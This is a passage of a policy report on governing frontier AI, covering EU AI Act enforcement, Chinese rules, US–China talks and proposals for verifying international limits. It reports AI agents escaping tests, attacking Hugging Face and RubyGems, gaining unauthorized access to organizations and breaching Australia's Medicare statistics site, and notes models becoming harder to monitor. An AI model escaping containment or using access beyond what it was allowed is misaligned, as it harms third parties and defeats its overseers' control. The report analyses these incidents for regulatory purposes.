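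The AI Act avoids the main weakness of the GDPR's one-stop shop, in which Ireland leads most cases against companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. The AI Office answers to the whole EU, so it has less reason to protect any one country's industry. National authorities were also slower to prepare than the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for the Act, though the deadline was August 2025.

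Centralization has two disadvantages here. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act also generally prevents member states from adding their own safety rules for the same models, so a national government could not easily make up for a slow AI Office. In the dispute over cookies, by contrast, France could act without waiting for Ireland.

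### From questions to possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers. Agence Europe counted more than 30 recipients, so the evaluation unit had about one employee per recipient. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Until the requests, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

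By then, AI agents had broken out of tests at several companies. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

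In October the AI Office sent both companies further requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

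Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. That would be quick compared with data protection, where the first large case against Meta took more than four years to produce a fine. But opening a case is easier than concluding one, and the companies will probably contest whether the Act applies at all.

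The EU's reporting rule has already covered more than California's. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared code (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

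The difference comes from a broader definition of an incident, which California could also adopt. The reporting duty also did not guarantee that the EU would hear about incidents early. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

### Does the Act apply to a test in California?

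The Act is a product law, so most of its duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore describes models used only for research or prototyping as outside the Act's scope. The Commission reads the Act more broadly and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model," starting with the main training run.

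The two readings are partly compatible. Suppose a developer trains a model in January, tests it in March and releases it in Europe in June. On the Commission's reading, the developer must have managed the risks from January onward, and the release gives the EU authority to check. If the developer scraps the model in April, there is no release to give the EU that authority. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts had not reached a consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

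It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, discusses a passage in the Act's preamble about developers that build a model into their own systems. If the system is used purely internally, the model may not count as placed on the market. This exception excludes models with systemic risk, which the preamble says should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, a preamble guides how courts read a law and cannot extend the law by itself, and the Act refers to putting systems into service in the EU.

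The most likely results are:

| What the developer does with a systemic-risk model | Do the EU's duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Offers it in the EU | Yes |
| Uses it only internally, in an EU office | Probably |
| Tests it abroad, then releases it in the EU | Yes after release; disputed for the test |
| Uses it only internally, outside the EU | Probably not |
| Sells it only outside the EU | Generally not |

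The case in the fourth row could matter most for safety. A company might use its strongest model for months to write code and design the next model without selling it to anyone. If all of that work stays in California, the EU has little authority over it, although an accident could easily affect European computers. SB 53 at least requires summaries of the risks from internal use. Few companies would withhold a model just to avoid the Act, because they would lose a lot of revenue, but they may have other reasons to withhold it.

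The Hugging Face case is less clear because the agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. If the Act covered Sol by then, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had failed to manage a known model's risks. That argument would be harder to make about the unreleased model in the same test. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

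### Do Bradford's conditions hold?

For people outside Europe, the Act matters mainly if companies apply its requirements worldwide. Bradford's theory gives five conditions for this.

The EU's market is easily large enough to give it bargaining power over companies that sell access to their models. It has about 450 million residents, many with money to spend on software, and all the leading American developers except Meta signed at least the safety chapter of the code instead of leaving. France alone, with about 68 million people, would have far less bargaining power, so regulating at the regional level makes a real difference. The EU has less power over developers that give away their model weights, because they may earn little in Europe and the Commission cannot effectively recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

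The EU has strong legal powers but may lack the regulatory capacity to use them. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. Three advocacy groups note in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own reports. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports, including figures on computing power. Outside experts could help the AI Office's 36 staff, but the office still needs people who know what to ask them.

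The Act is stricter than SB 53, so the third condition mostly holds. But a company that complies in Europe does not automatically comply in California. Gomez and colleagues found that the two laws use different categories of harm (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the Act. But this difference mostly affects reports. A model tested and secured to the EU's standard would probably be safe enough for California, which sets no standard of its own.

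The fourth condition, an inelastic target, holds for sales but not for research. European customers stay in Europe, so a company that sells to them must follow the Act even if it moves its headquarters from Paris to San Francisco. But a developer can easily run its riskiest experiments outside the EU, and Article 55 may not apply to those experiments unless the developer later releases the model in Europe.

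### One model with two sets of paperwork?

Researchers disagree most about divisibility, meaning whether companies can comply with EU rules in Europe without doing the same elsewhere. Christoph (2026), as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, expects companies to treat Europe separately. Under the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and had no reason to maintain a weaker version for other countries. Under the AI Act, companies can use the same trained model everywhere while varying their risk assessments and disclosures. Producing two sets of documents is cheap once a company has paid for the model.

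Christoph probably overstates the contrast with the GDPR, because many American companies kept weaker privacy rights for users outside Europe. The rest of the argument applies well to most of Article 53. For example, a developer can write technical documentation for the AI Office without showing it to anyone in Kenya or Canada.

Iradukunda (2025), also summarized by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. Christoph partly agrees, making an exception for frontier models because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model. But Christoph thinks the EU can shape these changes only if it specifies them early enough.

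The two therefore disagree less about frontier models than about how much of the code works this way. It depends on the measure:

| Safety measure | How easily can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Report to the AI Office | Very easily |
| Blocking certain requests or answers | Easily, by the user's location |
| Waiting before release | Easily |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Hardly, since one set of tests covers the model everywhere |
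| Removing dangerous material from training data | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, since a thief can use a copy from any data center |

The last three measures do the most to prevent a global catastrophe and are the hardest to confine to Europe. But a test gives people elsewhere less protection if the company responds to a bad result only by blocking requests from Europe.

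The companies' own safety frameworks fit Iradukunda's view. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had a published framework that linked dangerous model abilities to safeguards, and none of the frameworks limited the main safeguards to Europe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for instance, it tightened the security of the model's weights and added filters to block help with weapons of mass destruction, and both measures applied for customers everywhere.

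But the EU can't take much credit for this. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all more than a year before the code appeared. The experts who wrote the code drew on these frameworks, so the companies had some influence on the EU's rules too. Companies apply their safeguards worldwide because they find it convenient to have one policy, and they might have had the same policy without the Act.

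Later changes to the frameworks are better evidence, but they conflict. In September 2025, two months after the code listed harmful manipulation as a risk, Google DeepMind added it to its framework. The company said the addition built on its own research, but the timing suggests the code may also have influenced the decision. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, preferring to handle it through other policies. The code still requires OpenAI to assess manipulation, but the company can do so in a report for the AI Office rather than in its framework, as Christoph would predict.

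No one seems to have measured whether the Act has made models safer, inside or outside Europe. A good study might compare the safeguards on the same model for users in several countries, as researchers have done with website trackers. To check how well companies protect their model weights, it would need access to their internal records.

### Products that came late to Europe

A company can also respond to EU rules by keeping a product out of Europe, at least for a while. Several did so before Article 55 took effect:

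| Product | What happened in Europe | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a launch in about 180 countries | Questions from Ireland's data protection authority |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images, and Llama 4 | Licenses in 2024 and 2025 excluded developers based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable European regulation |
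| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived in February 2025, more than two months after the United States | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

None of these cases shows what companies do when the AI Act's safety duties apply. Data protection was the clearest obstacle for Bard, and much of Meta's complaint was also about data protection, since Meta wanted to train models on Europeans' posts. Companies want weaker rules, so they also have a reason to blame regulation for delays. A product may instead be late because the company has not finished translating it or lacks computing power.

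The cases show that companies can divide the market. In each one, the company released its product in other countries without waiting for Europe. A developer that dislikes a condition from the AI Office could also release a model in the United States first and negotiate with Brussels afterward. Until the model reached Europe, Europeans would have some protection from its faults as a product, but none from a hacker who used it abroad to attack a European hospital.

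Withholding a model from Europeans also provides little protection when its weights are public. Meta's licenses still allowed Europeans to use products that other companies had built with the restricted models, and anyone willing to ignore the license could download a copy.

### Other countries borrow the words

Other governments could also copy the Act. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, chosen because they have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies fall below SB 53's computing threshold according to published outside estimates.

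Schwab and colleagues recorded the relevant provisions, or their absence, in 20 jurisdictions across four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as strategies, guidance and draft bills. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

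Even the binding rules often reach AI indirectly. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the authorities involved had mandates older than the technology. A financial regulator, for example, might require banks to report failures, including those caused by AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Such rules can punish misuse, but usually only after someone has caused harm.

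So far, the de jure Brussels effect looks weak for frontier models. Schwab and colleagues credit the Act with establishing general-purpose AI as a regulatory concept. Other governments now use the term, but they have mostly not copied the duty that makes the EU's version strict. The study does not trace where each provision came from, so it doesn't show how many the Act inspired. It also counts provisions without weighting them by importance, although a single strong law could matter more than 50 pages of guidance.

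The count may also be premature. The Act is only two years old, while governments had decades to copy European data protection law. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the study, and Brazil and Chile are working on laws of their own. Still, two differences from the GDPR suggest that the AI Act will spread more slowly. Countries that adopted privacy laws like the GDPR could hope for easier data transfers from Europe, but the AI Act offers no comparable reward. And a small country that requires its own evaluations gains little if the developer already tests the same model for the EU.

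That second reason offers little comfort because other governments can't see the results. Developers send much of their evidence to the AI Office in confidence, so a regulator in Nairobi may know no more than the public does. Sharing the evidence with trusted foreign regulators would help them and burden developers very little, provided the regulators could keep it secure.

### The skeptics and the delayed rules

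In 2022, before the Act covered frontier models, Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, predicted that the original proposal would have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. He expected the effect to work for AI in products such as medical devices and on platforms that connect users across borders. Companies could adapt more local systems, such as hiring software for one employer, to each country's rules. A frontier model is closer to the first group because one model serves customers everywhere, so Engler's reasoning suggests that the Brussels effect could be stronger for frontier models than he predicted for the Act as a whole.

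Ben Crum, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that the EU should rely less on the size of its market. Crum sees more promise in "experimentalism," in which regulators try different approaches, compare the results and revise their rules. This suits AI, which changes every few months, and the code fits the approach fairly well because the EU can revise it without amending the Act. But regulators learn little from experiments unless someone measures the results, which neither the EU nor California has done so far.

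Schwab and colleagues describe a more political objection from Anton Leicht. He argues that Brussels could regulate foreign technology companies as long as few people were paying attention, but that the American government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic priority. He considers the EU's enforcement against frontier developers fragile, and concludes that countries without such developers should focus on how people use AI within their borders.

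The Commission faces pressure from the United States. When companies signed the code in 2025, the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing them to, according to Bertuzzi. The Commission has less reason than Ireland to protect jobs at Google or OpenAI, but more to fear from a trade dispute, because it also negotiates trade for the whole EU. Focusing on use within the EU would avoid that conflict but would do little about a stolen model or an agent that escapes from a test in California. Those are the cases in which Europeans depend most on what developers do.

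The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. Rules due in August 2026 will now apply from December 2027, and those due in August 2027 will apply from August 2028, according to 高. These delays support Leicht's claim that the Act is politically fragile.

The rules for frontier models have held up better than those for high-risk systems. Companies' duties and the Commission's powers both took effect on the original dates, and the AI Office used those powers within weeks. It helped that the frontier rules affect only a few companies, nearly all of them foreign, while the high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses. But this could also make the frontier rules easier to weaken if Washington offers something in return for leniency, since few European companies would lobby to keep them.

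## International agreements and rules beyond the US and EU for frontier AI

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare site, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

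The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. After reviewing billions of agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it occurred. The company then waited at least 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

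Australia's government wants to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Because OpenAI has customers in Australia, such a law could require the company to report a break-in promptly and fine it for missing the deadline. The law could do much less about the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. To catch the break-in sooner, someone would have had to supervise OpenAI's internal runs. The California and US federal governments are best placed to do that, but they would take on the burden of protecting Australians, who cannot vote for them.

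An international agreement could require the government of the country where a developer works to watch for harm to people in other countries too, and to pass on warnings. Governments adopted a similar convention for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to notify others if radiation from an accident could reach them.

### A model anyone can download

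The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, cancelling about a sixth of the gain over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

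Removing dangerous training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse requests, which anyone with the weights can reverse fairly easily. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though it could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Text about hacking may be harder to remove than text about biological threats because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

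A country that considers Moonshot's Kimi model too dangerous can stop local cloud companies from offering it and keep it out of government offices. It can also fine Moonshot if the company does business there, and prosecute people who use the model for crimes. None of this stops a criminal from running a downloaded copy on rented or private computers, perhaps in another country. The best time to intervene is before release, when only Moonshot and the Chinese government control the weights. Foreigners therefore depend on Moonshot's caution and on Chinese law.

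### What China requires

China's core rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act. Companies that offer the public a service that can shape opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this works much like a license. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and tells companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. By the end of 2024, the agency had registered 302 services.

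China's procedure is stricter than California's or the EU's because it requires approval before a launch. However, most of the 31 risks it covers concern a model's output, such as political content, discrimination and privacy violations. A model could pass every test question and still be capable of hacking into a foreign health agency. Chinese officials discuss loss of control and help with weapons mainly in voluntary frameworks.

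The 2023 rules also exempt companies that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China. Moonshot has to register its Chinese chatbot, but the rules do little to protect an Australian from an attacker who has downloaded the model's weights. EU law has a similar gap for exported pesticides. China could probably close its gap faster than a democracy could, because the Cyberspace Administration can issue binding rules without a legislative vote.

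Other countries have weaker tools. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks, but it does not specify which tests to run, and the maximum fine is only about $20,000. Britain has tested frontier models since 2023 without regulating their development. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the British government promised a law in 2024 but had not passed one a year later, and that Britain lacks the EU's power over markets and the American government's direct influence over the industry.

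### Do developers move to avoid rules?

AI companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. No leading developer appears to have left California over SB 53, the milder law that followed, but this is very weak evidence of how developers would respond to a stricter law, because SB 53 costs them so little.

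The best evidence that AI training can move to another country comes from American export controls on chips, which are unrelated to safety testing. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training a model on Nvidia chips in a rented data center. The controls restricted sending the chips to China but did not stop a Chinese company from renting them elsewhere. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that access too, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

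These engineers only had to fly abroad and rent servers, while battery recyclers took years to expand in Mexico. If a safety rule made training much slower or more expensive, developers could probably move some of it just as easily, as long as another country had enough chips and electricity. The largest runs are harder to move because few data centers can handle them. Whole companies can also move. Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, though mainly to reach foreign investors and customers rather than to escape safety rules.

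The United States could on its own respond to offshore training because its companies design most of the best chips. Few other governments control anything developers need as much, so the rest would have to rely on limiting access to their markets or on an international agreement.

### Many bodies, little authority

Four international efforts deal with advanced AI directly enough to matter here:

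| Body or agreement | Legal force | Verification | Known effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binds countries that ratify it; none had by March 2026 | Governments would report on themselves | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Institutes test models if developers agree | Companies fixed flaws that individual institutes found |
| UN scientific panel | None | No power to inspect | None known |
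| Seoul summit commitments (2024) | None | No official inspector | Several companies published safety frameworks |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. As of March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed it but none had ratified it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect. Even then, it might change little for frontier developers, because it exempts national security and most research, and each government can choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures."

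Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, formed the network of safety institutes in 2024. China is not a member. The members have run joint tests to make their methods more consistent, but the clearest improvement in safety came from a national institute working directly with a company. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a session with ChatGPT's agent. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A company would have faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate.

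The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February, over American objections. The panel summarizes evidence and does not regulate anyone. Its work could still be useful, because governments need agreed facts to decide when to tighten a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's members relied on similar assessments when they sped up the phase-out of CFCs.

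The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with what Ritchie and colleagues call the first major declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The declaration placed no duties on companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. By March 2025, the research group METR had counted 12 companies with such frameworks, nine of which had published their first one after the summit. The summit probably prompted some of those nine to publish, though customers and expected laws also gave them reasons to. Eight companies had still not published a framework, which was the easiest part of the promise, and nobody could penalize them.

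### Washington and Beijing talk

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers, including those that publish their weights. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a separate dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House said the dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

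Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the US and China would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

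A quick warning through the channel could still prevent retaliation if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company and officials in Beijing mistook it for a military attack. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work. But a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach and weeks more to report it, and American federal law gives frontier developers no specific duty to report such incidents to Washington. A domestic reporting duty would therefore make the channel much more useful.

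Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne reports that he gave a narrower version in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A strike by a single drone might fall under the first version but not the second. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement, only that Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

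None of this would have required Moonshot to test Kimi before publishing it. In an opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

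### How would anyone catch a cheater?

A binding agreement would need to make cheating unattractive. In the simplest model, a country or company cheats if:

gain from cheating > chance of detection × penalty

If cheating is worth 10 and the penalty is 40, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of cheaters to deter cheating. If a secret lead in AI is worth 100, even catching every cheater would not be enough without a larger penalty.

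*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies, as existing bodies do for aviation safety and money laundering. Inspectors would check whether a country's own regulator enforces the international standards. As a penalty, members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

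Certification would therefore have real consequences, unlike the Basel Committee's grades. It resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade limits but would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Members could more easily block cloud services and chips. The strength of the threat would also depend on which country it targeted. A trade ban by the United States, China and Europe would frighten almost any smaller country, but if the United States stayed out, the members would hurt themselves badly by cutting off its AI products. A milder alternative, modeled on reciprocity in banking, would have each government hold its own developers to the rules of the countries they sell to.

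In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter focused on detection. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter doesn't specify who would use the tools or what would happen to a country that broke an agreement.

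Shavit (2023) had described one such tool in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were processing. Developers would keep records of their large training runs, and inspectors would take chips at random and check whether the snapshots matched the records. The chance of catching a hidden run is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the hidden run)^(number of chips inspected)

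If a hidden run used 1% of a country's chips, inspecting a sample of 300 chips would catch it about 95% of the time, so inspectors would not need to visit every data center. But the sample can only include chips that inspectors know about, so they would miss smuggled or secretly produced ones. Automated research is also harder to recognize than a training run, because thousands of agents designing experiments may use chips in much the same way as agents working for paying customers.

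In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

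An inspector with access to a model could measure this quickly using text the developer had never seen. That would not reveal a hidden second model, so the plan would also need something like Shavit's inspections, or protected whistleblowers. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error and can make it more capable without improving its prediction of text.

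Companies in a pact would also struggle to punish a cheater, because expelling it would free it from the limits. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law unless governments approved it. Unless Chinese developers joined, the limits would mainly determine which country reached them first. Governments could solve some of these problems by writing the limits into law and withholding chips from companies that ignored them.

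### One organization or several?

Even governments that wanted such rules would have to decide whether to put them under a single international organization or many overlapping ones. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp compare these options using the history of other international regimes. A central body has more political influence, avoids duplicated work and makes it easier for poor countries to participate, because they need to send experts to only one place. It can also stop countries from taking a dispute to whichever forum suits them best.

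But central bodies are slow, and they get slower as they add members. Cihon and colleagues cite trade talks in 1947 in which 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38%. A central body also has to choose between having many members and having demanding rules. UNESCO's AI recommendation, for example, has the support of 193 countries, as Golpayegani and colleagues note, but is not legally binding.

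Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be best, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further and argue that only distributed cooperation can keep up with AI. Speed is a good reason to let several institutes develop tests, but not to divide responsibility for a limit on dangerous models, since a developer could then work wherever the limit was weakest. A small agreement among the countries that have frontier developers or make advanced chips would avoid much of this trade-off, because it could impose demanding rules without waiting for 193 governments.

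### Will an agreement come in time?

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025), considers even that unlikely. He argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI safety because it can regulate its own developers. Verification would require both superpowers to let outsiders near models that they increasingly treat as strategic secrets, and smaller countries have no leverage over either. He sees these problems, rather than a lack of clever designs, as the obstacle.

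Leicht's second argument is that governments disagree about how important AI is, and each will change its mind as the technology advances, perhaps several times during one negotiation. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical product regulation. When AI became a major political issue, more senior politicians took over, reopened earlier compromises and nearly let the law fail. A treaty would take longer and involve more governments.

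He therefore expects agreements to be narrow and to follow a shock, such as a large cyberattack or an arms race that becomes too expensive. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear program, which addressed one danger from one country and which China and Russia both supported. Experts should prepare short proposals that leaders can adopt in the middle of a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly concludes that a lasting system may emerge only when failing to act clearly does more political harm than coordinating.

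Events since then mostly support Leicht. The incident channel is narrow, came from the two leaders rather than a long negotiation, and followed a summer in which AI agents escaped. He was less right about incentives, since by late 2026 the heads of several leading developers wanted some kind of limit and the two governments were at least discussing how to test models before release.

The ozone treaty partly answers his argument about timing, because it began modestly and governments tightened it repeatedly. An AI agreement could also start small, for example with prompt notice of cross-border incidents, and add tests later. However, CFCs were easier to give up than a valuable but dangerous AI capability would be.

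Reacting to a crisis also works only if the damage can still be contained. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them, and Australia could repair its website. If a published model turned out to help people make biological weapons, governments at an emergency summit could restrict the next model but not retrieve existing copies of this one. A reactive agreement would come too late for that danger, even if it is the only kind governments will sign.
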